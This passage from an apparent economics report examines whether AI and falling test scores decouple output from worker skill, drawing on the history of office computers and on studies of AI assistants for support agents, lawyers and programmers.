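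Productivity also rises when firms produce the same amount with less labour. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that falling hours have driven the gains since 2022, as they did in the 2009 recession, whereas hours were rising in the early years of the personal computer. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) attributed strong productivity in 2026 to solid output and slow growth in hours, at a time when wages were not keeping up with inflation.

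One would expect hours to fall if machines were replacing people. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), concludes that this is happening in the information and communication industries, where output rose while employment fell. He thinks the first job cuts there corrected for overhiring during the pandemic, but that this no longer explains the continuing cuts. In the economy as a whole, the labour force is also growing slowly, which would hold down hours with or without AI.

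Official figures may understate what AI has done so far. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock describe a "productivity J-curve" for technologies with many uses. Firms first have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Statisticians count the cost of doing so, but they don't count the improved organisation as output, as they would a new office building. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later it is too high, because firms benefit from an asset that is not counted among their inputs. With earlier technologies, the first phase could last more than a decade.

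### How slowly the workforce changes

A simpler explanation for output growing while scores fall could be that few of the pupils who did worse have started work. Suppose a career lasts 40 years and each year a new cohort replaces a retiring one of the same size. Ten cohorts then make up a quarter of the workforce. If their score deficit rises evenly from zero to 0.28 sd, it averages 0.14 sd and lowers the workforce average by 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035 sd.

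Estimating the effect on output requires a value for skill. Hanushek uses the relation between test scores and pay to estimate that a loss of 0.28 sd lowers a person's lifetime earnings by 7.7%. If pay reflects what people produce, a loss of 0.035 sd lowers skill per worker by about 1%. With labour's share at 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, output falls by about 0.6%. Spread over ten years, that lowers growth by 0.06 percentage points a year, a fifth of the December revision to American productivity growth.

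The table continues the example, on the assumption that scores never recover but fall no further.

| Years since the first weaker cohort started work | Share of workforce from weaker cohorts | Average deficit of the workforce | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.035 sd | 0.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.105 sd | 1.7% |
| 30 | 75% | 0.175 sd | 2.9% |
| 40 | 100% | 0.245 sd | 4.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 0.280 sd | 4.6% |

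The drag is about 0.12 percentage points a year in the second, third and fourth decades, twice as much as in the first, so most of the damage comes long after the tests are taken. The full effect takes 50 years to appear, close to the "almost five decades" in Égert, de la Maisonneuve and Turner's *An innovative new measure of human capital* (2022).

The example exaggerates the loss so far, because the cohorts with the largest deficits have mostly not started work. An eighth-grader who took the American test in 2024 is now about sixteen. But the example may be too optimistic in assuming that adults keep the skills they had when they left school. The OECD followed people born in the same years from one adult survey to the next, and in nearly half of the countries, older adults had lost more than 20 points in literacy. In Korea, Poland and four other countries, even people who were 27 to 34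 in 2023 had become less skilled since the first survey. Some decline with age is normal, and presumably earlier generations experienced it too. But if people now lose skills faster in adulthood, the average will fall sooner than it does in the table.

### Two estimates of what the loss costs

Hanushek estimates that restoring skills to their 2013 level would raise American GDP by 6%, the larger of the two best-known estimates. He starts from the finding that, over several decades, economies grew faster in countries whose pupils did better on international mathematics and science tests, after allowing for how rich the countries were at the start. He then applies this relation to the gap between American scores in 2013 and 2024 and projects output with and without the gap.

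*Measurement Counts*, a summary of this research on Hanushek's website, says that years of schooling do not help explain growth once test scores are included. In this approach, skill also affects the growth rate, so a country with weaker skills falls further behind every year.

OECD economists Andrews, Égert and de la Maisonneuve (2024) estimate in *From decline to revival* that slower growth in human capital explains nearly one sixth of the slowdown in productivity growth over recent decades, mostly because of the quality of education as measured by PISA. To get a long enough record, they updated a World Bank collection of international test results, which gave them an average for 14 countries going back to 1970 (Skolo, *OESO over Productiviteit en onderwijskwaliteit*, 2025). Their measure of human capital weights each cohort's scores by its place in the working-age population, so it accounts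 for the slow turnover of workers.

One sixth of the productivity slowdown is a modest amount. Annual potential growth in OECD countries, meaning the growth an economy can sustain, is about one percentage point lower than in the late 1990s, mainly because productivity growth has slowed. If slower productivity growth accounted for the whole decline, human capital would explain about 0.17 points of it. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness* says only that falling scores "can potentially explain" one sixth, and it gives more prominence to weak business investment and a loss of economic dynamism.

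The estimate also concerns slower growth in human capital, not a decline. Because pupils tested after 2012 are still a small part of the workforce, much of the slowdown probably came from people who left school earlier, whose skills exceeded their parents' by less than in previous generations.

Andrews and colleagues project that continued falls in PISA scores could reduce long-term growth in multi-factor productivity (also called total factor productivity) by nearly 3%. Taken literally, this would turn growth of 1% a year into 0.97%. The 3% may instead refer to the eventual level of productivity, as in related work by Égert and colleagues. In their simulations, a country that raised its scores from the OECD median to the average of the top three would eventually become 3.4% to 4.1% more productive, but its productivity would not keep growing faster after that.

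Much of the disagreement with Hanushek comes from this choice between levels and growth rates, but the choice matters less for this century than one might expect. Over 75 years, the average loss in the table's example is about 3% of output, or about 5% if firms also invest less because labour is less effective. The relation between scores and pay therefore implies a loss not far from Hanushek's 6%, even without assuming that skill changes the growth rate. The gap between the two approaches would widen in the next century.

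### Do higher scores cause growth?

The strongest criticism of Hanushek's work, by the education researchers Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017), is that he compared test scores with growth over much the same years, although pupils need decades to become a major part of the workforce. They instead compared scores from 1964 to 2003 with growth from 1995 to 2014, and found that scores could explain 11% of the differences in growth, down from 57%. If they are right, a projection based on the original relation is far less certain than it seems.

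Their test also has weaknesses. Twenty years is a short period for measuring long-run growth, and this one includes the 2008 financial crisis, which hit some countries much harder than others for reasons unrelated to schooling. The choice of years matters a great deal. The critics noted in an article for NORRAG, an international education network, that the World Bank's 2018 *World Development Report* compared the same scores with growth over a different, later period, from 1970 to 2015. That allows for some delay, but most of the years in which pupils took the tests still fall within that period.

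The critics then used the adult survey, which avoids the problem of delay because it tests people who are already of working age. In another NORRAG article, they reported virtually no relation between adults' skills and economic growth. OECD economists found a robust positive relation between adult skills and labour productivity, but they looked at the level of productivity, whereas the critics looked at how fast economies grew. Both findings can be true if skilled countries are richer without growing any faster, which would favour the OECD's approach over Hanushek's.

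Test scores may correlate with the level of productivity partly because rich countries can afford better schools. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2009) tried to show that skill also causes growth. In one test, they studied immigrants in the United States. Test scores in an immigrant's home country helped to predict the earnings of those who had gone to school there, but not of those from the same country who had gone to school in America. This makes it unlikely that the scores merely reflect national culture. The result is good evidence that schooling makes workers more productive, but it cannot show how much a country's growth would change if its schools improved.

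The estimate of one sixth is also open to doubt. Égert and colleagues found a strong correlation between human capital and productivity across 53 countries in 2020, but a weaker one when they followed OECD countries over time. Explaining why productivity slowed depends on the weaker correlation, because a slowdown is a change over time. Andrews and colleagues also point to smartphones and social media as causes of falling scores. If digital technology lowers pupils' skills and separately changes firms' productivity, it would account for part of any relation between scores and productivity.

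The United States came 34th in mathematics in PISA 2022, below the OECD average, yet its economy has done well, which is hard to square with a simple link between test scores and growth. Hanushek attributes this to the basic structure of the economy and to highly educated immigrants, especially in science and engineering. A country can thus make up for weak schools by attracting people educated elsewhere. He doubts that the United States can count on this in future, and rich countries cannot all do it by recruiting from one another.

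His use of average scores raises another problem. If growth still depends on a skilled few, as Joel Mokyr argued it did in industrialising England, then a fall in the average caused by weak pupils doing worse overstates the harm to output. Schleicher reports that the United States even increased its share of top performers over the past decade. But modern economies have fewer jobs for people who cannot read well. Low performers in PISA struggle to understand simple texts and to relate units to price, which matters in shops and warehouses as well as offices.

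### When machines can read and calculate

Hanushek's relation comes from decades when people had to do nearly all the reading, writing and judgement at work. If AI takes over part of that work, the historical estimates would no longer fit the economy, and a given loss of skill should reduce output by less. In the model of artificial labour described earlier, output depends on human skill only through the share of tasks that people still do. If that share halved and nothing else changed, a 6% loss of output would shrink to about 3%.

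The remaining tasks may, however, need more skill than the old ones. Hazan cites a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, of American job advertisements from the three years before and the three years after ChatGPT's release. Demand was 16% more likely to fall for skills that AI could automate, and 7% more likely to rise for skills that it could augment. The same jobs often required both kinds of skill. An employer might therefore pay less for someone who can draft a report and more for someone who can tell whether it is right. PISA found large declines in the reading skills of evaluating information and combining evidence, so pupils may be getting worse at the skills that AI makes more valuable.

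Workers' skills may also affect how quickly AI spreads. The training and reorganisation in Syverson's J-curve require people who can learn new methods, and the OECD says AI's benefits depend partly on how skilled and adaptable workers are. A less skilled workforce could therefore reduce output both by producing less itself and by delaying the use of AI.

For the next few decades, the sizes of these effects matter more than whether the old relation holds exactly. The OECD's central estimate is that AI will add 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the G7 over the next ten years. In the worked example, the loss of skill subtracts 0.06 points a year at first and about 0.12 later. If both figures are roughly right, output can rise faster than before while the workforce becomes less skilled, even if skill remains as valuable as it was in the twentieth century. BMO's range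 of private-sector forecasts starts at 0.1 points a year, which would not quite offset the later loss.

That comparison counts only what workers produce with their own skills. Lower skill could reduce output much more if it also slows discovery or the adoption of new technology. The comparison also treats skill as a single quantity, but employers pay for particular abilities, and a new machine can raise the value of some while lowering the value of others.

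## Office computers: which skills employers paid for after clerical work was automated

Between the 1970s and the 2010s, computers took over much of the calculating, filing and record-keeping that offices had paid clerks to do. The American firms and industries that adopted computers employed more graduates, and from about 1980 the gap between graduates' pay and everyone else's widened. Economists often generalise from this episode when they predict how AI will affect the value of skill.

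The growing number of graduates should, on its own, have lowered their pay relative to other workers. Their relative pay rose instead, so demand for them must have grown even faster than their number. Economists call this pattern *skill-biased technical change*, meaning that new technology raises the demand for skilled workers relative to others. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) estimated that relative demand for graduates grew by about 4% a year between 1970 and 1998. But they agreed with critics that the term only labels the pattern and doesn't explain what computers did to make educated workers more useful.

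### Routine and non-routine tasks

Their own explanation starts from tasks, which they call *routine* if a machine can do them by following explicit rules that a programmer has written. Adding up a long column of figures is routine, even though people find it hard. Reading a scrawled cheque is easy for people, but it was not routine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules for doing it. It relies on tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in 1966 when he observed that people know more than they can tell.

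Computers replaced workers in routine tasks and complemented them in non-routine ones, above all in analysis and in dealing with people. A lawyer with a fast and complete search of the literature does better legal research, for example, but still has to make the argument. Autor and colleagues express this in an equation for output:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital. β, which lies between zero and one, sets how strongly output responds to non-routine work. Because L_R and C are added together, a computer can replace a clerk at routine work, but it cannot replace anyone at non-routine work. Suppose β is 0.5 and cheap computers quadruple the total amount of routine work while non-routine work stays the same. Output then doubles. An extra hour of non-routine work becomes worth twice as much, and an extra hour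 of routine work half as much.

This economy has strong decoupling only for skills that computers could replace, such as arithmetic. If clerks forgot how to add, firms could buy a few more computers and output would barely change. But output would fall if managers forgot how to analyse a problem or persuade a customer, because no computer of the time could do that work. Autor and colleagues don't show whether clerks did become worse at arithmetic, because they measured the tasks in people's jobs, not how well people could do them.

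### What computers changed in American jobs

The measurements combine employment data for 1960 to 1998 with scores from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which government examiners had rated how much of each kind of task an occupation involved. The scores are expressed as percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average for each kind of task is 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average rose by 6.8 points for analytical tasks and 11.5 points for dealing with people. It fell by 8.7 points for routine mental tasks and 4.3 points for routine manual tasks.

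Both kinds of routine work were still growing in the 1960s. Earlier technology had created paperwork for people to do, and the number of clerks rose rapidly in the nineteenth century, but computers could do the paperwork in place of people.

Most of the shift after 1970 took place within industries, and it was largest where computer use grew fastest. The industries that later computerised showed no shift in the 1960s, so firms probably did not just buy computers where work was already changing. The shift also occurred among people with the same level of education, most clearly among those who had finished high school or spent some time at college.

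Secretaries' work changed while their job title stayed the same. In the government's 1976 careers handbook, secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By the 2000 edition, many were training new staff and doing research on the internet.

Autor and colleagues estimate that shifts in tasks can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates, with almost half of that effect coming from changes within occupations. The estimate is only illustrative, because firms choose computers and reorganise jobs at the same time, so neither simply causes the other. The findings also depend on how tasks are scored, since with a broader measure of routine mental tasks, the link to computers was clear only in the 1990s.

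### Fewer jobs in the middle

Clerical and factory jobs paid middling wages, so their decline is part of what economists call *job polarisation*, in which employment grows in well-paid and badly paid occupations and shrinks in between. The table covers five of the twelve occupational groups in Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025). The 2018 shares are calculated from the paper's average changes per decade.

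| Occupational group | Typical hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Share of US employment, 1980 | Share of US employment, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | $22 | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| Professionals | $20 | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Factory production | $16 | 16.6% | 8.6% |
| Clerical and administrative | $14 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Personal services | $9 | 4.3% | 6.7% |

Clerical work's share of employment fell by almost a quarter and factory production's by about half, though imports probably explain some of the factory losses. The losses were in middle-skilled jobs, as they had been among English manual workers before 1850. In England unskilled jobs had grown, but in the United States most of the growth was in high-skilled jobs, so the average American job came to need more skill.

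### Falling demand for cognitive work after 2000

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that this demand for skill did not last. In their account, American demand for cognitive tasks, meaning the work of managers, professionals and technical staff, began to fall in about 2000. Graduates then took less skilled jobs and pushed less educated people into even less skilled jobs or out of work. A degree became partly a way to win jobs such as clerk or barista over less educated applicants.

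The proposed cause is that firms need more skilled people while they are installing computers than afterwards. A firm that adopts computers has to redesign how it works, and Beaudry and colleagues treat the new way of working as a lasting asset, which they call organisational capital. Once the new system is running, the firm needs skilled staff only to maintain it. Demand for skilled staff therefore rises during installation and then falls, though it stays higher than it was before computers.

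Investment figures fit this account. Relative to GDP, American spending on computer hardware rose until 2000 and then declined, while spending on software levelled off. The management services industry, which includes computer consultants, hired graduates rapidly in the 1990s and then shrank. If the industry had kept growing at its earlier pace, the share of young graduates in cognitive jobs would not have fallen.

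Beaudry and colleagues admit that the employment figures could instead reflect an unusually strong boom around 2000, between two deep recessions, with no lasting change in the demand for skill. But if they are right about the mechanism, strong demand today for people who can install AI and reorganise firms around it would be a poor guide to how many skilled people those firms will need later. A rising share of graduates among clerks would also be weak evidence that clerical work had become harder.

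### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers could have opposite effects on two similar jobs. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and looked into discrepancies. Inventory clerks checked and recorded stock and worked out prices. Both jobs involved many routine tasks, and computers took over many of them.

In 1980 the United States had 1.62 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks, who typically earned $13.07 an hour after adjusting for inflation. By 2018 their number had fallen by 32% to 1.11 million, and their hourly pay had risen by 39% to $18.17, compared with roughly a quarter for all workers. If hours per clerk stayed the same, employers spent only about 5% less on accounting clerks in total. Over the same period the number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

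Autor and Thompson explain the difference with two assumptions. The first is that an expert can do everything a less expert worker can do, but not the other way round. The second is that when machines take over some of a job's tasks, the worker still has to do all the others, because tasks are hard to separate. For instance, an employee who has travelled for work has to sort out the receipts, since nobody else knows what they were for.

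Suppose an accounting clerk divides the day equally between copying transactions (skill level 2), adding up totals (3) and tracing errors (7). If software does the copying and adding, the average skill the job requires rises from 4 to 7. Clerks who can trace errors get through more of them and earn more, while people who were only good at copying can no longer do the job. If software traced the errors instead, anyone with a skill level of 3 could do the job, so more people would apply and pay would fall. Something like this happened to inventory clerks when scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, leaving them with counting and stacking.

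Autor and Thompson measured expertise in 303 occupations by the words in official descriptions of each job's tasks. They counted rare words specific to a field, such as an electrician's "conduit", as signs of specialist knowledge. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations over a decade was associated with about 5% less employment. Clerical and administrative work gained expertise faster than any other group between 1980 and 2018, but only by about 0.12 standard deviations.

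The measure works poorly for managers because phrases such as "prepare plans" contain few rare words. It is also unclear how much of the rise in pay went to clerks who stayed and how much reflects better-qualified replacements. In either case, employers were paying for more skill. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in employment, which is that more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping.

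Some office jobs had no hard tasks left to protect them. The researchers classified every task that typists and bank tellers did in 1977 as routine. They therefore could not calculate what expertise would remain without the routine tasks, and left both jobs out of part of the analysis. Employment of telephone operators collapsed, contrary to the model's assumption that every job keeps some work machines cannot do. Accounting clerks did well because people still had to trace errors.

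In the model, automation raises output whether it replaces the easy tasks or the hard ones. Output can therefore grow while a job comes to need more skill, like the accounting clerk's, or less, like the inventory clerk's.

### Education and cognitive ability

Education and job descriptions measure what people can do only indirectly. *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage* (Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella, 2026), which is discussed in *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025), uses a direct measure of cognitive ability from a large British survey. It covers white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984. Those born before 1955 had little contact with computers at work, and later generations had much more.

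Graduates became more productive relative to non-graduates from one generation to the next, as expected from skill-biased technical change. But among people with the same education, the productivity gap between the most able third and the least able third narrowed. It narrowed most among graduates in non-routine and cognitive jobs. Lifetime earnings rose substantially for the least able graduates and fell slightly for the others. The productivity figures are estimates from an economic model, since nobody observed what each person produced.

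If computers were responsible, they made education more valuable and ability less valuable. A decline in ability would then reduce output less than it used to, and a decline in education would reduce it more. It is hard to tell whether the fall in PISA scores is more like a decline in ability or in education, because reading and mathematics results depend on both.

Bigoni and colleagues warn that a comparison of generations also reflects every other change in society. In Britain, for example, universities expanded greatly, which changed who became a graduate. Other studies have found that pay became more unequal among people with the same education, which does not fit well with a smaller reward for ability. Evidence from surgery supports that idea better, since robots improved the work of less skilled surgeons and reduced the lead of the best.

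### When machines can do non-routine work

In 2003, Autor and colleagues wrote that computers could not yet do work that demanded flexibility, creativity or complex communication, because a programmer had to specify each step. AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI has thereby overcome the limit Polanyi described. Computers can now acquire tacit knowledge, although they can rarely pass it on to people in words.

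The equation for the computer era then needs a second kind of machine:

Q = (L_R + C_R)^(1−β) · (L_N + C_N)^β

As machines that do non-routine work become cheap and plentiful, analysts face the situation that clerks faced in 1980. An extra hour of human analysis is worth less, and a decline in people's analytical skill has less effect on output. The history of office computers therefore supports the claim that automation raises the demand for skill only as long as people keep important tasks that machines cannot do.

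The effects will differ from job to job. Autor and Thompson expect AI to take over the simpler parts of a senior software engineer's work, such as standard code and routine debugging, making design skill more valuable. For a junior engineer, writing basic code was the expert part of the job, so once AI does it, people with less training could enter and starting pay would fall. If AI can diagnose illness, nurses could do more of what only doctors do now. Patients would get more care from a workforce with less medical training on average, and doctors' pay might fall.

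It is uncertain how long people and machines will share the work. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly outperformed either alone, until the person's help no longer improved the computer's play. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not very different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

### What employers ask for now

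The Burning Glass Institute found that job advertisements have shifted from skills that AI can automate to skills that it can augment. So far this resembles the computer era, but it is not yet clear whether the jobs became harder. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, that depends on whether the skills employers dropped were the difficult part of the work. Falling entry-level hiring could also make the average advertisement more demanding without changing any job, since senior posts require more experience. And when graduates compete for clerical work, as Beaudry and colleagues describe, employers can ask for more than the work needs.

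By mid-2025, AI was building web pages and customer interfaces, but employers still wanted experienced engineers who could design and maintain whole systems, according to *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a policy report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The report predicts that demand for this harder work will also fall as AI improves, and that social skills will hold their value better than mathematical ones. It cites the economist David Deming, who found in 2017 that jobs requiring both kinds of skill had grown fastest, while jobs requiring mathematics but little social skill had declined.

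Deming's finding predates generative AI, so it cannot show how AI affects either skill. The American Enterprise Institute also notes that in 2023 unemployment among liberal arts graduates was about half the rate among computer scientists and engineers, but few firms had reorganised around AI by then.

Job advertisements also miss occupations that do not exist yet. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. New work tends to pay more because few people have the expertise for it at first. This has been one of the main ways human skill kept its value while machines took over older tasks. It depends on people mastering new work before machines do, and machines that learn from examples may master it soon afterwards.

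## Customer-support agents: AI raised output and some of the learning lasted

Customer support adopted AI early and was the setting for the first study of generative AI in a real workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The weakest agents gained the most, and some agents seem to have kept part of the gain when the assistant broke down.

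### A staggered rollout

The company sells business software to small American firms. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in text chats that take about 40 minutes each. The AI assistant used a GPT model from OpenAI, two years before ChatGPT was released. It followed each chat and showed the agent possible replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

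The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two people could train the agents and the budget covered a limited number of licences. Agents on the same team therefore got it at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's work changed after getting the assistant with how the work of agents without it changed over the same months. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the result if they favoured agents who were already improving. But the effect was similar for 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for a pilot.

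The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 0.30, from an average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed, so on average agents worked faster without doing worse work.

The researchers ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. With it, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the highest fifth solved no more than before. By these figures, the weakest agents went from about 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9, close to what the average agent had managed without help. The best agents' success rates and customer satisfaction scores fell slightly. The assistant's suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have sent an adequate suggested reply when they could have written a better one.

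New agents also improved faster with the assistant. After two months, those who had it from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

### How the best agents' habits spread

Support chats leave a complete record, including how long the agent took and whether the customer's problem was solved. The firm that made the assistant trained its model on these records and marked the chats of agents whom the company considered top performers. The model could pick up habits that nobody had written down. For example, top agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. When a customer described a similar problem, the assistant suggested the kind of reply that had worked before. It passed on some of the top agents' tacit knowledge by example, without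 having to put that knowledge into words for people, which Autor and Thompson doubted computers could often do.

The pattern of gains fits this account. Agents who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained almost 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. The assistant shortened chats by 15% for the problems an agent had seen least often and by 10% for the most familiar ones, as expected if it made up for missing experience. Weak and strong agents also began to write more alike, although a change in customers' questions could have contributed.

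### Work during outages

Agents who solve more problems with an assistant may just be copying its suggestions without learning anything. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined outages, in which the software failed for between a few minutes and a few hours. In September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed the system during a test, and almost no chats received suggestions. During outages, chats should have become as long as they were before the assistant arrived if agents had only been copying, and even longer if relying on it had eroded their skills.

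During outages of the assistant, chats were 15–25% shorter than before agents had it. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during outages than before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start worked much faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them were no faster, even after months of access. The researchers think agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted.

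Both groups had kept practising, so the difference between them makes it less likely that practice alone made agents faster. But agents chose how closely to follow the advice, and those who followed it closely may have been keener to learn.

The estimates are also imprecise because outages were rare, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems. Agents' chats were only 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working, so the figures, taken literally, would mean that agents gained more when it was down. Noise or easier chats during outages are more plausible explanations.

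An agent can finish a chat quickly without solving the customer's problem, and the researchers could not see whether agents had solved the problems in these chats. The outages also lasted only a few hours, so they cannot show what agents would remember after six months without the assistant. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, therefore treats the outages as suggestive evidence rather than as a long-term randomised test of retained skill. They are still evidence against the claim that help from AI always makes people less able.

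### Other tests of what workers keep

A European financial company provides clearer evidence that AI can teach, because its call-centre agents never used AI during calls. Trainers used to base their coaching on three calls per agent. In 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive an AI analysis of all their agents' calls. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* that calls then became about 10% shorter, with a reduction of 17% for newer agents and 7% for longer-serving ones. The agents must have improved their own skills, though with so few teams, another difference between the teams could explain part of the result.

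Experiments in which people lose an AI tool have had less encouraging results. *AI and Worker Learning* (2024) reports a randomised experiment with people who pick groceries for the delivery company Instacart. AI made them faster but reduced how much they learned from repeating the task, and their speed dropped when they lost the tool. They then learned faster and may have caught up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI for arithmetic or reading did worse and gave up more often after losing it than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who worked on logic puzzles by themselves improved more than those who relied on AI. Larger gains with AI do not always last at work either. The junior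 patent lawyers mentioned in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) on average kept no advantage in a later task without it.

Tsipursky suggests that the difference comes from how people use the advice. A support agent can adapt a suggestion, watch the customer's reaction and use the lesson in the next chat. Someone who copies a finished answer misses that practice. This is a hypothesis, because the studies did not directly compare the two ways of using AI.

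### When AI narrows the gap between workers

Other research on support work also found that weaker agents gain more. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 new agents, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. Customer ratings of the weakest fifth of agents rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of the best fifth fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. The best agents used the suggestions in only 18% of their chats, so they probably did not rely on them too much. But using AI led them to spend longer on other customers' chats before returning to each customer, which may have made the service worse.

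AI has also narrowed performance gaps outside support work. In a randomised experiment described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an AI assistant closed 75% of the performance gap between people with less and more education. The less educated group with AI did better than the more educated group without it.

AI can also widen the gap between weaker and stronger workers. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and passed the rest to 40 sales agents. The weaker agents became slower because their remaining cases were harder, while the skilled ones had more time for the conversations that mattered. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in April 2023, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any work on the coding site GitHub over the next two working days, while experienced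 programmers' overall output did not change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, suspect that beginners had been losing time on faulty code from ChatGPT, which was much less capable than today's AI.

According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its answers are reliable. Results are worse when users have to judge the advice themselves, as entrepreneurs in Kenya did with open-ended business advice. If this explanation is right, AI should narrow gaps in more kinds of work as it becomes more reliable. Time may also matter, since *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that AI evens out differences in skill when time is short but helps experts more when there is no time limit.

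### Replacing skill and teaching it

At the software company, output came to depend less on each agent's skill. By the rough figures above, the weakest fifth of agents solved about 30% fewer problems per hour than the average agent before the assistant was introduced. With the assistant, they solved about 17% fewer than the new average. A company that had to hire less able agents would therefore lose less output if it used the assistant. This is a weak decoupling of output from skill, because skill still made a difference. At Alibaba, too, the best-rated agents stayed well ahead of the weakest after both groups received an assistant.

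Yet the outages suggest that agents who used the advice also became more skilled. That contradicts the step in the case for decoupling where people lose skills because they practise less. The assistant augmented the agents' work, and they kept practising because they still had to choose each reply and deal with the customer.

The gap between weak and strong agents could have narrowed because weak agents learned, because the assistant supplied skill they lacked, or both. The difference matters to the company because, during an outage, the gap should stay narrow if weak agents learned but widen again if they relied on the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped agents in the outage analysis by how closely they had followed suggestions, not by their earlier skill, so it is unclear how much each effect contributed.

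The gains are unlikely to be the result of weaker agents leaving, which can also raise an average. The study tracked the same agents over time, and new agents with the assistant appeared less likely to quit. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, have registered a randomised trial with thousands of sales and support staff that should help to separate the effects of learning and departures.

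### Where the next model's examples would come from

The assistant depended on skilled agents, whose chats were part of its training data. During the study, top agents came to follow its suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop working out their own answers, later models will have fewer good examples to learn from. This matters most when the company changes its products and old answers no longer work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant was getting worse. Agents who started with a more recent version gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had, but the study was too short to rule out a slow decline.

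Companies could pay their best agents to keep producing examples. One manager told the researchers that some call centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. If companies hired fewer beginners, experts might become rare, and it would be harder to find agents who could do this work.

A company that records which replies solve customers' problems could also train a model on successful chats, even when AI wrote the replies, and would then need fewer human experts. But it has to measure success well. Alibaba's assistant improved average customer ratings without reducing the share of customers who came back with the same problem. A model trained only on ratings might learn to please customers without solving more of their problems.

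Alibaba has since tested AI that replies to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 647 support agents in August 2024. AI handled standard questions, which made up less than 10% of chats, while agents supervised it and took over when it failed. Chats became shorter on average, but customers gave lower ratings to those the AI handled. Agents coped well with technical problems the AI could not solve, but less well with customers who were already frustrated. They also gave more attention to the chats they still handled from start to finish. Wang and colleagues warn that agents who only supervised might lose their skills over time, since they would no longer get the practice that the software company's agents had apparently learned from.

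## Patent lawyers, programmers and pupils: better work with AI, uneven learning without it

The support agents lost their AI assistant by accident and only for a few hours at a time, so the outages were a rough test of what they had learned. Three experiments took AI away on purpose from American patent lawyers, programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, and pupils at a Turkish high school. AI clearly improved the lawyers' and pupils' work and may have made the programmers slightly faster. When all the participants then worked without AI, some who had used it did better than those who had not, but others did no better or much worse.

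### Performance with AI and skill without it

*Performance* here means what a person and a tool produce together, and *skill* means what the person can do alone. Employers mostly see performance. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston says people can perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI", without developing those skills themselves.

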